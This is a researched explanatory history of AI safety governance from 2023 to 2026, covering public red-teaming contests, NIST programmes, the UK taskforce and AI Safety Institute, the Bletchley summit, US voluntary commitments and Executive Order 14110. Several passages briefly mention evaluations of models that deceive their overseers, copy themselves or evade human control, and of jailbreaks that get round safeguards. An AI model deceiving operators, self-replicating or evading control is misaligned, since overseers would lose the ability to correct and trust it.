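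*Experimental Publics*, whose authors observed the contest, distinguishes between collecting feedback to improve a system and letting the public take part in overseeing it. The DEF CON test was only as useful for improving the models as the companies chose to make it. As a form of public oversight, it gave more than 2,000 people direct experience of how the models fail, but no power over what happened next.

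Neither purpose covers models' most dangerous abilities. A state cannot sensibly ask a crowd of volunteers to test whether a model can help someone make a nerve agent, and most volunteers could not tell whether its advice was correct. Both governments gave such questions to the expert institutes they founded later in 2023.

### Public contests after 2023

AI Village changed the design of the test for DEF CON 2024. The 495 participants examined one named model, OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI, a research institute that publishes its models openly. They had to argue that a flaw they had found called for a change in the model's public documentation. A panel from OLMo's safety programme ruled on the reports and paid cash for successful ones, as described in *To Err is AI* (2024).

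The second contest, in 2024, solved two of the problems of 2023, because everyone knew whose model was being tested and somebody had to respond to the reports. But it needed a developer willing to accept public criticism, and in 2023 the large companies had insisted on anonymity, or at least accepted it. CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024) found the second contest less flashy and more procedural than the first.

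Other governments also adopted public testing. Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, says it held a contest with Humane Intelligence in late 2024 on bias across nine countries and languages, and a second contest in 2026. In spring 2025, UK AISI worked with Gray Swan, a security company, on a public contest in which participants made 1.8 million attempts against 22 anonymous models. Every model failed many times.

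### ARIA and the report that did not appear

The US agency NIST adopted the idea of public assessment. On May 28, 2024, it launched Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA), a programme to which developers could voluntarily submit models, according to Mintz's *NIST Invites AI Developers to Submit Models for Risk Assessment Testing* (2024).

ARIA tests an application at three levels, according to the pilot plan from NIST (2024). Model testing confirms that the application can do what its developer claims. Red-teaming looks for harmful outcomes and stress-tests the safeguards. In field testing, people use the application so that assessors can judge what happens. The DEF CON event covered only red-teaming. Combining the levels is an improvement because field testing can give some idea of how often people encounter the failures that red-teaming shows are possible.

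Humane Intelligence ran the pilot's public red-teaming in September and October 2024. Any adult living in the United States could join online, and 457 people enrolled (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025, *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*). Participants tested three language models in three roles, trying to get harmful food advice from a meal planner, factual errors or nonsensical plans from a travel adviser, and spoilers from a film and television guide. The spoiler task was presumably a harmless stand-in for protecting confidential information.

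The best performers could go on to a second exercise, held in person from October 24 to 26, 2024, at CAMLIS, a conference on machine learning and information security in Arlington, Virginia. Four developers submitted office software that uses generative AI, including a tool that makes video from text. Two teams attacked the products across six categories of risk from a NIST guide to generative AI. They also judged whether the guide was useful for this kind of work.

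The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* says the teams found 139 new ways to get past the systems' safeguards. It reports about 40 participants, though Kennedy and colleagues wrote that the organisers chose them from the 30 highest scorers online. The results have not been published, reportedly for political reasons.

One participant confirmed in *unofficial publication* (2025), a blog post, that the team had written a report on the flaws that was never published. The post notes that this was in January 2025, the month Donald Trump returned to office, and invites readers to draw their own conclusions. The timing hints at a motive but does not prove it. *WIRED* magazine made the story public that August, when new federal guidelines were already calling for the same kind of testing.

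Kennedy and colleagues presented the exercise at the same conference a year later and still called the partner at CAMLIS "undisclosed", although The Decoder had described the event as part of ARIA. The nonprofits that organised the DEF CON test had said in advance that they would publish the results. The public learned less about the CAMLIS exercise, in which they worked with a government body.

### The evaluation platform of July 2026

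On July 27, 2026, NIST launched another voluntary programme, the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE). According to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) Overview & Road Map* (2026), developers submit models to an isolated system, which runs them on unseen data. This secrecy matters because a model trained on the test questions can score well without having the ability the test is supposed to measure. Participants learn how their models compare with others on the same data and metrics (NIST, 2026).

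AITE therefore provides the comparison between models that was missing at DEF CON, but it lacks most of the event's other features. Members of the public do not put questions to the models, and nobody tries to make the models misbehave.

The first three tasks involve analysing images in quantum science, genomics and public safety, according to NIST's programme page, *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*. Reading a genomic image correctly is a test of ability rather than safety, so Defense One's *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (2026) overstates the case for now in describing the programme as focused on safety analysis. NIST plans to add more tasks, some of which could deal with safety more directly.

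Two weeks later NIST asked for comments on a draft guide to help organisations design their own AI evaluations in four stages, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026). The guide lets each organisation choose what to test for, much as the 2023 framework lets it choose how much risk to accept.

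## Britain's bid to be the home of AI safety regulation, June to November 2023

On June 12, 2023, Rishi Sunak opened London Tech Week with a speech that was largely a pitch to investors about taxes, visas and start-ups. He also said he wanted Britain to be "not just the intellectual home but the geographical home" of global AI safety regulation (*PM London Tech Week speech*, 2023). He said Britain would host the first global summit on AI safety later that year, and that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had promised the government "early or priority access" to their models for research and safety purposes.

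The promise let the companies give officials priority access after a model's release, when a test could no longer affect the decision to release it. Sunak did not say whether officials could examine a model's inner workings or only exchange messages with it, as any customer can.

The tone had changed since the white paper ten weeks earlier. In it, ministers had written that rushed regulation "would risk stifling innovation". The law firm Mishcon de Reya thought this line summed up the whole document (*Government white paper proposes five principles for AI development and use*, 2023). Now Sunak was citing AI pioneers who warned of "the most extreme risks of all". Public warnings probably explain much of the change. In May, hundreds of AI executives had signed an open letter that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war (The Week, *Rishi Sunak’s gambit*).

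In the speech, Sunak sounded more worried about AI than his ministers had in March and offered to host global regulation in Britain, but he proposed no bill and no new duty for any company. Another law firm, Stephenson Harwood, was therefore only half right when it thought, in *UK's regulatory approach to AI continues to shift* (2023), that the speech continued a move towards greater regulation. In an October address at the Royal Society, *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023), Sunak said that Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate" and asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand.

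### Why Britain, and what it might host

Ministers based their case for British leadership on expertise and speed. In the summit announcement, *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence*, they ranked the country third in AI, behind the US and China, and put the industry's British workforce at 50,000. Google DeepMind had its headquarters in London, and OpenAI and Anthropic had just opened offices there. Sunak also said Britain had four of the world's top ten universities.

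Ministers also said that leaving the EU allowed Britain to act more quickly. That was a reasonable claim in June 2023, when the EU was still negotiating the AI Act and Congress was not close to passing an AI law. As a government outside both the EU and the US, Britain could hope to talk to each of them and to the companies. President Biden encouraged this, telling Sunak he was looking to him to "lead the effort" on international action, according to Alliance News' *Rishi Sunak to pitch UK as 'geographical home' of AI regulation* (2023).

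But Google owns DeepMind, and OpenAI and Anthropic are American, so Britain had many of the experts but little legal power over their employers. Matthew Gill of the Institute for Government, a London think tank, argued that Britain could offer a flexible alternative to the EU's rules, but that the alternative would carry less weight from outside the larger trading bloc. Gill was otherwise fairly positive about the prime minister in *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit gamble paid off*. The Week reported that Sunak "bristled" when someone in Washington asked him whether a "midsize country" could be the home of AI safety regulation.

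It was also unclear what Britain would host. In early June *The Times* reported that Downing Street was considering a global AI authority in London, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna, according to Eastern Mirror's *UK PM Rishi Sunak planning global AI watchdog* (2023). The IAEA sends inspectors to check that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. Altman of OpenAI had promoted such an agency for AI and had met Sunak the week before, according to *Rishi Sunak wants to launch a global AI watchdog*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

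The other model was CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva that European countries run together. Sunak's plan for his Washington trip included both the watchdog and an international AI research body under CERN, according to the Wilson Center's *Sunak Meets with Biden*. Sajid Javid, a former chancellor, thought the two ideas complemented each other and particularly liked the "very controlled environment" that a CERN for AI would provide (Information Age's *Rishi Sunak lobbying for launch of UK-hosted global AI regulator*).

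An IAEA for AI would have inspected other people's models, while a CERN for AI would have built or studied its own. Inspection would have needed the consent of at least the US and China, and there was little sign that they would give it. A comment piece in UnHerd (2023) criticised the whole idea, complaining that Britain, once a pioneer of computing, now wanted to be a "bureaucratic overlord".

Sunak mentioned neither model in his London speech. By October he was taking inspiration from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research but does not carry out inspections. In less than five months, the proposal had shrunk from an inspectorate to a panel of experts.

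### Building a team inside government

The Foundation Model Taskforce was the part of the plan that Britain could carry out alone. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, was a venture capitalist who had founded the start-up Songkick and co-written an annual report on the state of AI since 2018. He reported directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary, which ministers copied from the taskforce that had secured Britain's Covid vaccines. The UK government said Hogarth had agreed to sell his personal holdings in companies that built foundation models or safety tools for them.

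When Ian Hogarth arrived in June, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology employed one frontier AI researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had three years' experience and had paused his PhD to join. The taskforce, by then renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce, published its first progress report on September 7 and put its researchers' combined experience at 50 years (Frontier AI Taskforce, 2023). Its second report put the total at 150 years by October 30 (Frontier AI Taskforce, 2023).

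The government lacked experienced people most of all, so measuring the research team by its years of experience made some sense, even though the total rises with every hire regardless of what that person produces. Hogarth called persuading experienced people to join the hardest part of the work. He admitted that the Taskforce could not compete with companies on pay and had to recruit people who cared about its mission.

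The Frontier AI Taskforce recruited some of its staff from universities. Yarin Gal of Oxford became research director and kept his academic post, and David Krueger of Cambridge helped plan the research. Others had worked at DeepMind, Microsoft or AI safety nonprofits. Jade Leung left OpenAI, where she had worked on the governance of advanced AI, and Rumman Chowdhury joined soon after running the DEF CON contest. The advisory board included AI researchers such as Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, and security officials, including the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency.

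The Taskforce, only a few months old, also worked with 11 outside organisations. ARC Evals, for example, had tested OpenAI and Anthropic models before release for "autonomous replication and adaptation", roughly the ability to copy themselves and keep going without human help. Trail of Bits, a security firm, studied how AI might affect cyberattacks, and Apollo Research looked for models that deceive the people in charge of them.

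The Taskforce was slower to get access to the models than to hire staff. In the October report, more than four months after the companies promised access, Hogarth wrote that the Taskforce had been working with them "to secure" it. Four days earlier, Sunak had told the Royal Society that the companies had "already trusted the UK with privileged access". Both statements could be true if access had begun but was incomplete, though Sunak's audience would have got the more flattering impression.

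### The AI Safety Institute

At the Royal Society, Sunak also announced that Britain would set up the world's first AI Safety Institute (UK AISI). It opened on November 2, the second day of the summit, with the Taskforce's researchers as its core and Hogarth still as chair. The Taskforce's other work, on new uses of AI in public services and on Britain's own AI capabilities, stayed in the department, as Markson (2023) reported in *Government AI taskforce to become an institute*. UK AISI could therefore concentrate on safety in a way the original Taskforce could not.

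The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), defined its mission as to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. It would evaluate advanced systems, do basic safety research and pass information between companies, governments and the public. The first evaluations were to cover four areas:

- whether a model could help people do harm, for example with cyberattacks or chemical weapons
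- its effects on society, such as bias and manipulation
- how well its safeguards resisted attack
- abilities that might let it escape human control, such as deceiving its operators or copying itself.

The department gave two main reasons for doing this work inside government. Companies ran most of the existing tests themselves, and outsiders could not verify the results. Tests that bear on national security also require secret knowledge. In a letter to a House of Lords committee, Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, added that such tests could have legal consequences for private testers (Donelan (2023), in *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*).

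UK AISI had no regulatory powers. It would not set rules, certify any system as "safe" or take responsibility for decisions to release a model. Refusing to certify models was sensible, since tests can miss problems. Giving the institute no say over releases was a political choice, and it meant that officials who found something alarming could do little except warn the company.

Even the testing depended on the companies' goodwill, because they had promised the Taskforce access in June and the department wrote only that it "will seek" the same access for UK AISI. The government promised to keep funding at the Taskforce's 2024–25 level every year until the end of the decade, as long as UK AISI could show that it still needed the money.

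The US and Singapore agreed to work with the UK's AI Safety Institute on testing, and Japan and Canada welcomed the institute. The German government was "interestedly taking notice" of its foundation, according to a note in the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. Nearly a year after Hogarth's arrival, the institute had more than 30 technical researchers.

### Who came to Bletchley Park

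The summit took place on November 1 and 2 at Bletchley Park, where British codebreakers had worked during the Second World War. About 150 people attended, including Vice President Harris, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, and the heads of the main AI companies. Elon Musk also attended, and Sunak interviewed him afterwards on X, Musk's social network.

The Taskforce opened the first day with ten-minute demonstrations of misuse, harm to society, loss of human control and unpredictable progress. Ministers, company staff, academics and campaigners then discussed the risks. On the second day a smaller group of political leaders and companies discussed what to do about them.

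The main argument before the summit was about inviting China. Some critics wanted to exclude China, and others doubted that it would agree to anything. Sunak told the Royal Society that no serious AI strategy could leave out one of the world's leading AI powers. A week before the summit, however, he could not guarantee that anyone from China would come (South China Morning Post's *UK PM Rishi Sunak warns against rush to regulate AI*). China attended and endorsed the declaration. In his closing speech, *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), Sunak said both groups of critics had been wrong.

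He was right about the declaration, but China does not appear among the governments in the second day's agreement on testing, which Sunak described as a deal between "like-minded" governments and AI companies. Britain had included China in the general discussion of risk but kept it out of the practical work on models, which would involve sensitive information. This may well have been the only arrangement the US would have accepted.

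### What the declaration says

Twenty-eight countries and the EU agreed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which the UK government published. New Zealand joined a year later. The signatories warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm", deliberate or unintentional, from the most capable models. They were especially concerned about cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation. They said developers of unusually powerful systems have a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety.

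The signatories planned to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, while each country developed its own policies, which might differ according to national circumstances and law. The EU, which was finishing a binding law, and Britain, which was not planning one, could therefore both sign. British officials also included a recommendation that countries consider a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach to regulation, wording close to the title of the March white paper.

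The Bletchley Declaration set no deadlines for its signatories, though they said they looked forward to meeting again in 2024. The text was weak but could still be useful. It was the first document in which the US, China and the EU all accepted that general-purpose AI might cause a catastrophe, and officials from any of them could now cite it.

### The agreement on testing

On the second day, ten countries, the EU and ten companies endorsed a plan for testing the next generation of models. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the chair's statement of what they agreed, says that governments would build up their own ability to test, work towards shared methods and, when it was safe, share results with other countries where a model would be used. Tests should cover dangers to national security, public safety and society, and take place before and after release.

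Sunak called the statement a "landmark agreement" to test new models before release, but its terms were weaker. Governments recognised that they had an "increasing role" in ensuring that outside evaluations took place, and the companies agreed to support "appropriate independent evaluation and testing" of their next models. The statement did not define "appropriate" or set out what should happen after a bad result, so a company could still release the model without breaking the agreement.

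Still, it was an advance on June. Ten companies had accepted outside testing in principle, whereas only three had promised access before. The new ones included Meta, Mistral AI and Musk's xAI. Seven developers had also published their safety policies a few days before the summit, at the British government's prompting, so outsiders could at least compare what these companies did with what they had said they would do.

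Several participants suggested that the voluntary commitments would eventually need a legal footing, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). Others proposed that governments should sometimes presume a model dangerous until its developer had proved it safe, or should start testing models during training. The participants left these proposals for later summits. Sunak had told the Royal Society that laws would have to wait for better understanding, but people at his own summit were already discussing what the laws might contain.

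### The origin of the International AI Safety Report

Sunak had proposed "a truly global expert panel", nominated by the countries and organisations at the summit, to write a report on the state of AI science. The countries agreed to a slightly different arrangement. The British government commissioned Bengio to chair the report, which he would write with a group of academics, and a panel of government representatives would advise them. UK AISI would house the secretariat for what became the International AI Safety Report.

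The UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023) limited the planned report to a summary of existing research on frontier AI, with no new research or policy recommendations. It was to be published before the next summit. These limits made it easier for governments with incompatible policies to support the work, but left readers without guidance on how to respond to the findings.

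Bengio already sat on the Taskforce's advisory board and had commented on the British discussion paper on frontier risks, *Capabilities and risks from frontier AI* (2023). Few people had comparable standing, and these ties do not cast doubt on his independence as a scientist. But Britain had chosen the chair and ran the office, which gave it more lasting influence than the declaration did.

### How far Britain led

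Supporters could point to solid achievements. The countries behind the declaration included the leading AI powers and accounted for most of the world's population and economy, as ministers told the UK Parliament in *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023). Britain also had a working government AI safety team when most governments had nothing similar. Gill thought the results would have seemed at the upper end of what was plausible two weeks earlier.

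The Center for AI Safety gave a more theoretical reason to welcome the new institutes in *National Institutions for AI Safety*. The Collingridge dilemma is that governments know little about a new technology while it is easy to control, and by the time they understand it, it may have spread too far to control. A body that tests new models could give governments evidence sooner. The argument is good, although the Center was a partner of the Taskforce, and evidence helps only if somebody can act on it in time.

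Many critics, including experts in Computer Weekly's *Sunak sets scene for upcoming AI Safety Summit*, thought the government was paying too much attention to speculative catastrophes and too little to harms that AI was already causing. The engineer Lionel Tarassenko warned in the University of Oxford's *Expert Comment* (2023) that extrapolation is "a very inexact process". Even the CBI, Britain's main business lobby, was glad that Sunak would not rush to regulate but wanted him to balance his global role with immediate, effective governance of AI at home (CBI (2023)).

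The critics were right that the effort went into frontier AI, since the declaration's agenda, the testing plan and Bengio's report all dealt with it. But the organisers had not ignored present harms. Participants talked about bias, fraud and elections, and many wanted governments to tackle these alongside the risks from frontier AI. UK AISI's remit also included effects on society.

Critics had a better argument about law. Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute wrote in Oxford Sparks' *Expert Comment* (2023) that Sunak's claim not to understand AI was "overly bleak" and ignored years of research on its risks. Uncertainty about what future models might do is a reason to write rules for them carefully, but a much weaker reason to delay rules on, say, biased recruitment software, which researchers already understood fairly well.

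The complaint that companies had too much leeway is also largely justified. They decided what access to give, and firms that UK AISI was to test supplied admiring quotes for its launch. Gill found Sunak's conversation with Musk "oddly deferential". But Sunak had ruled out an early law, so he needed the companies' cooperation. About six months later, officials began drafting a law for the most powerful models, according to sources in GZERO Media's *The UK is plotting to regulate AI*.

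The US may have upstaged the summit. Biden signed a long executive order on AI (Executive Order 14110) two days before it began, and his administration announced its own AI safety institute the same week. Sunak got the headlines, but GZERO Media (2023) wrote that the order gave people "something more to pore over". Gill thought British influence might already have peaked.

Under the testing agreement, governments took responsibility for ensuring outside evaluations of models "developed within their countries". Eight of the ten participating companies were American, and Google owned a ninth, DeepMind. The tenth, Mistral AI, was French.

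## The US executive order and safety institute, July 2023 to January 2025

The US government was much better placed than the UK government to compel American AI companies, but the Biden administration began with voluntary commitments, which it obtained from seven companies in July 2023. Three months later, President Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the largest models to report to the government. Donald Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office.

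### What the companies promised

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments on July 21, 2023, according to the White House fact sheet in AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).

The companies pledged to test each model before release for biosecurity and cybersecurity risks and for wider effects on society, with independent experts doing part of the testing. They also pledged to share information about risks with one another, governments and researchers.

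On security, the companies promised to protect the weights of unreleased models and to help outsiders find and report flaws. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and a thief who copies them can run the model without the developer's consent.

The companies committed to developing watermarks or similar signals so that users would know when AI had generated a piece of content. The detailed commitment covered sound and images but not a chatbot's written answers.

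The companies' other three commitments were to publish what each model could and could not do, to prioritise research on risks to society, and to build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change, though they would presumably have done the last of these anyway.

The July commitments applied only to models more powerful than GPT-4 and any other model then on the market, so companies did not have to change their existing products (Wang, Huang and colleagues, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, 2025). The companies said they intended to keep the commitments until regulations on the same issues took effect.

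Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined on September 12. For these companies, the commitments applied to any model more powerful than their own best model. This made more sense than a threshold based on GPT-4, which a firm like Salesforce might never exceed. Officials called the commitments "an important bridge to government action" in the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Apple became the sixteenth company to join in July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024).

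### How well they kept their promises

The White House created no mechanism for checking on the companies, so journalists and academics did it instead, mostly from public documents.

A year after the companies made their commitments to the White House, the independent researcher Zach Stein-Perlman thought most were technically meeting most of them, but often weakly. He told Transformer, for its article *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, that Google, Microsoft and Meta paid outsiders to report flaws but excluded jailbreaks, which are ways of getting round a model's safeguards. The commitment was worded so vaguely that this arguably complied. Microsoft and Meta also did not appear to test whether a model could copy itself, although the commitments explicitly mentioned this. Meta replied that it did test for autonomous cyber abilities.

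Wang and colleagues assessed the companies much more thoroughly. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats, and looked for evidence in what the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on about 76% of them, and the whole team discussed the rest.

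The average company met 53% of the indicators. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, came last with 13%. The July 2023 signatories averaged 69% and the September ones 45%.

Companies scored worst on protecting model weights. Eleven, including Meta and Nvidia, met none of the three indicators, and no company met all three. Wang and colleagues give the average as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, but only 17% is possible given these scores. Companies scored best on labelling, averaging 92%, partly because those without audio or image models passed automatically. The eight with such models averaged 84%.

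Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that their red-teaming covered every danger on the White House's list. They were also the only two to get credit for sharing non-public information with the government.

These scores measure what companies disclosed, which may differ from what they did. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish information, and companies have good reason not to disclose how they protect their model weights. The scoring was lenient elsewhere. For example, Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

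The 53% average means that, 17 months after the first companies signed, an outsider could not confirm nearly half of what the companies had promised. It does not mean that they broke half their promises. The study also cannot show how much the commitments changed the companies' behaviour, since some, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, might well have red-teamed their models anyway.

### Reporting under the Defense Production Act

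Executive Order 14110, which Biden signed on October 30, 2023, added a legal duty under the Defense Production Act. This 1950 law gives the president broad powers over private companies to meet national defence needs.

The order, as printed in the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), told the Commerce Department to require reports from companies developing "dual-use foundation models", or intending to. These are general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters that are good at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public health, or that someone could easily modify to be good at them. The order gave three examples:

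- helping non-experts to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- finding and exploiting software flaws automatically
- evading human control through deception.

A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards, presumably because users sometimes get round them.

A company cannot tell from this definition whether a model it has not yet trained will qualify. The order therefore set compute thresholds, to apply until Commerce defined better criteria. Developers had to report any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the threshold the EU later adopted. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23. A fairly small specialised model might be more useful for designing a pathogen than a much larger chatbot.

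Developers had to tell the government about their training plans, who held the model weights, and how they protected training and the weights from attack. They also had to report the results of red-teaming and what they had done to make the model safer. Until NIST issued guidance on red-teaming, the reported results had to include any tests related to biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, self-replication and the use of tools to influence real events.

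Owners of very large computing clusters had to report each cluster's location and total computing power. The threshold was a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second, at which a cluster would take about 12 days to perform 10^26 operations. The order also required Commerce to propose rules under which American cloud providers would report foreign customers who trained large models that might be useful for cyberattacks.

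Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security sent companies a mandatory survey on January 26, 2024, two days before the deadline. In September it proposed collecting the information every quarter. Under the proposed rule, published in the Federal Register (2024), companies would report any qualifying training run or cluster planned for the next six months, then answer the bureau's questions within 30 days. The bureau wrote that the threshold for models was still higher than "all or virtually all models in use", so the duty mainly covered the next generation of models.

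By October 2024, companies had told the Commerce Department about their red-team results, training plans and large computing clusters, according to the White House's *Key AI Accomplishments* (2024).

### What the order could not do

The order required little of AI developers beyond reporting, the lightest of the binding rules that Anderljung and colleagues had described. Developers did not need a licence to train or release a model. The order gave officials no power to delay a release or require a fix, even if a test result was alarming. It required companies to report the results of red-teaming but did not clearly require them to do any.

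The Defense Production Act also kept the reports confidential, unless the president decided that secrecy was contrary to the national defence. Officials might therefore learn of a danger months before a model's release without the public knowing.

The reports could still be valuable, because early warning would give agencies time to prepare defences or put private pressure on a developer. A company that ignored the survey was also defying a legal demand.

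### Tasks for federal agencies

Most of the order gave instructions to agencies. Stanford HAI's *Tracking U.S. Executive Action on AI* lists 150 requirements. NIST had to write guidance on generative AI and red-teaming, and the Department of Energy had to build tools to test whether models could produce nuclear, biological or chemical threats. Other requirements covered critical infrastructure, civil rights, workers and the hiring of AI specialists.

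In a framework for synthetic DNA, the White House science office asked manufacturers to screen orders for dangerous sequences and to check their customers. Companies had a reason to follow it because the government planned to require that, from 2025, federally funded researchers buy only from suppliers that did.

On the order's first anniversary, the White House announced that agencies had completed every task due in the first year, more than 100 in all, on schedule. Stanford HAI had checked earlier claims of this kind using only public information. It could verify 11 of the 21 tasks (52%) that the White House called complete after 90 days, and 49 of 69 (71%) after 180 days. Agencies may have completed the other tasks without documenting them publicly.

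GAO, the audit office of Congress, checked 13 management and hiring tasks due by the end of March 2024 and found all of them fully implemented. Budget officials told the auditors that the government had hired more than 150 people for AI work since the order (GovExec, 2024). The White House put the figure at more than 250 by October.

The agencies did well by these measures, but many of the tasks only required them to write a plan, a report or a proposal. For example, Commerce could meet its deadline on cloud providers by proposing rules that were not yet binding.

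### The US AI Safety Institute

Vice President Harris announced the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI) while she was in Britain for the Bletchley summit. The Commerce Department set it up inside NIST to develop tests, evaluations and guidelines for advanced AI. Like its British counterpart, it had no power to regulate.

US AISI also had a consortium for outside organisations, which all 16 companies with White House commitments joined. Wang and colleagues gave every company credit for taking part in a forum for sharing information, but found no evidence that companies used the consortium to give the government information that was not already public.

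NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* announced separate agreements between US AISI and Anthropic and OpenAI on August 29, 2024. US AISI would receive major new models before and after their release, study their risks with the companies, and suggest safety improvements in collaboration with UK AISI. The agreements were not legally binding, according to Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*. They came ten months after the executive order and more than a year after the same two companies promised Britain early or priority access. By the end of October, US AISI had begun testing models before release.

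Two parts of the Commerce Department were now dealing with the same companies. The Bureau of Industry and Security could demand written reports, but the order gave it no right to examine models. US AISI had the technical staff to examine them but needed the developer's consent.

No statute established US AISI. In October 2024 Biden signed a national security memorandum that gave the institute a central role in the government's testing of advanced models, and the White House called the memorandum the institute's "formal charter". But the next president could withdraw a memorandum as easily as an executive order.

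### Objections to the order

Republicans soon attacked the use of the Defense Production Act. In December 2023 Cathy McMorris Rodgers, who chaired the House Energy and Commerce Committee, called it inconsistent because Biden had not used the same powers to speed up environmental permits for chip production, according to Axios' *GOP digs in on Biden's use of defense powers for AI* (2023). Politico's *Conservatives prepare attack on Biden’s AI order* (2024) quotes Senator Mike Rounds as saying "There's not a national emergency" on AI. The administration replied that AI's threat to national security justified using the law.

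The legal objection was that the order misused the Defense Production Act. Twenty state attorneys general wrote to the commerce secretary, arguing that the Act lets the government promote and prioritise production, but not act as a gatekeeper for a new technology. Nancy Mace, the Republican chair of a House subcommittee, cited their letter at a March 2024 hearing, published as the House Oversight Committee's *White House Overreach on AI* (2024). She added that emergency powers should be temporary, while AI would not be going away. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, also concluded that the order fell outside the Act's definition of "national defense" and differed from its past uses, which had addressed concrete supply and production crises. The National Taxpayers Union's *Recent Defense Production Act Use on AI & Drug Manufacturing* urged Congress to consider reforming the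 Act before renewing it.

The Bureau of Industry and Security answered that the Act expressly lets the government collect information for studies of whether American industry can support national defence. Manufacturers were already putting AI into military aircraft and cyber defences, so officials needed to know whether the most powerful models were reliable and secure. In the bureau's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), Alan Estevez, who headed the bureau, presented the reports as a continuation of its long-standing industry surveys.

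This reply is fairly strong because the critics focused on the Act's powers over production and said less about its separate power to gather information. It is less convincing as a defence of requiring quarterly reports, indefinitely, on matters such as self-replication, because those reports look more like safety supervision than a study of industrial capacity. Trump revoked the order before any court decided the question.

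Critics also worried about smaller firms. Mace feared that having to share critical data with the government could "scare away would-be innovators". The bureau estimated that at most 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, all of them well-resourced, so small firms had little to fear in 2024. It expected the reports to take 5,000 hours a year in total, which for 15 companies is about 333 hours each, or two months' work for one person. The bureau also expected more companies to cross the thresholds as the technology advanced, but it could raise the thresholds.

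I find the objection about data security more persuasive. Mace quoted John Villasenor of the Brookings Institution, who warned that the reports would give hostile states a "target list" of American AI infrastructure. She also mentioned a hack of Commerce Department emails the year before, according to The Washington Times (2024). The bureau accepted that the information was "extremely sensitive" and asked the public how to store it. The Act's confidentiality rule binds officials but does not prevent hacking.

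A broader complaint was that Biden had taken over a decision that belonged to Congress. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told the hearing that the order treated AI services as "guilty until proven innocent" and that Congress should write a national policy instead. His description of the order was wrong for frontier models, which companies could still release without anyone's approval. His call for a national policy was reasonable in principle, but Congress was not close to agreeing on one. Its members introduced more than 120 AI bills in 2024, and few had left committee by the autumn, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

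Gerald Connolly, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, replied that Republicans' own witnesses at an earlier hearing had praised the order as a first step and asked Congress to do more. He responded to the fear that rules slow innovation by quoting Rumman Chowdhury, an organiser of the DEF CON contest: "Brakes help you drive faster."

### The revocation, and what survived it

In January 2025, Trump revoked Biden's Executive Order 14110 through Executive Order 14148, according to a note to the US Code in CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*. Another order that month required his advisers to review all the policies, regulations and other actions agencies had taken under Biden's order (Federal Register, 2025).

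The effects depended on what each measure had rested on.

| Measure | What it rested on | After the revocation |
|---|---|---|
| Reports on large training runs and clusters | Executive Order 14110, using the Defense Production Act | Lapsed |
| Quarterly reporting rule | The same | Never became final |
| Rules for federal agencies' own use of AI | A memo from the White House budget office | Later rescinded |
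| Guidance and reports that agencies had finished | Mostly Executive Order 14110 | Subject to review |
| US AISI | A decision by the Commerce Department | Continued, under a new name from June 2025 |
| Agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI | The companies' consent | Did not depend on the order |
| Voluntary commitments | The companies' promises | Not withdrawn |

The biggest loss was the reporting duty, the only part of the package that had required frontier developers to give the government information. The quarterly reporting rule was still a proposal in November 2024, according to AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). A final rule would have been harder to remove, because an agency normally has to go through a public process to repeal one.

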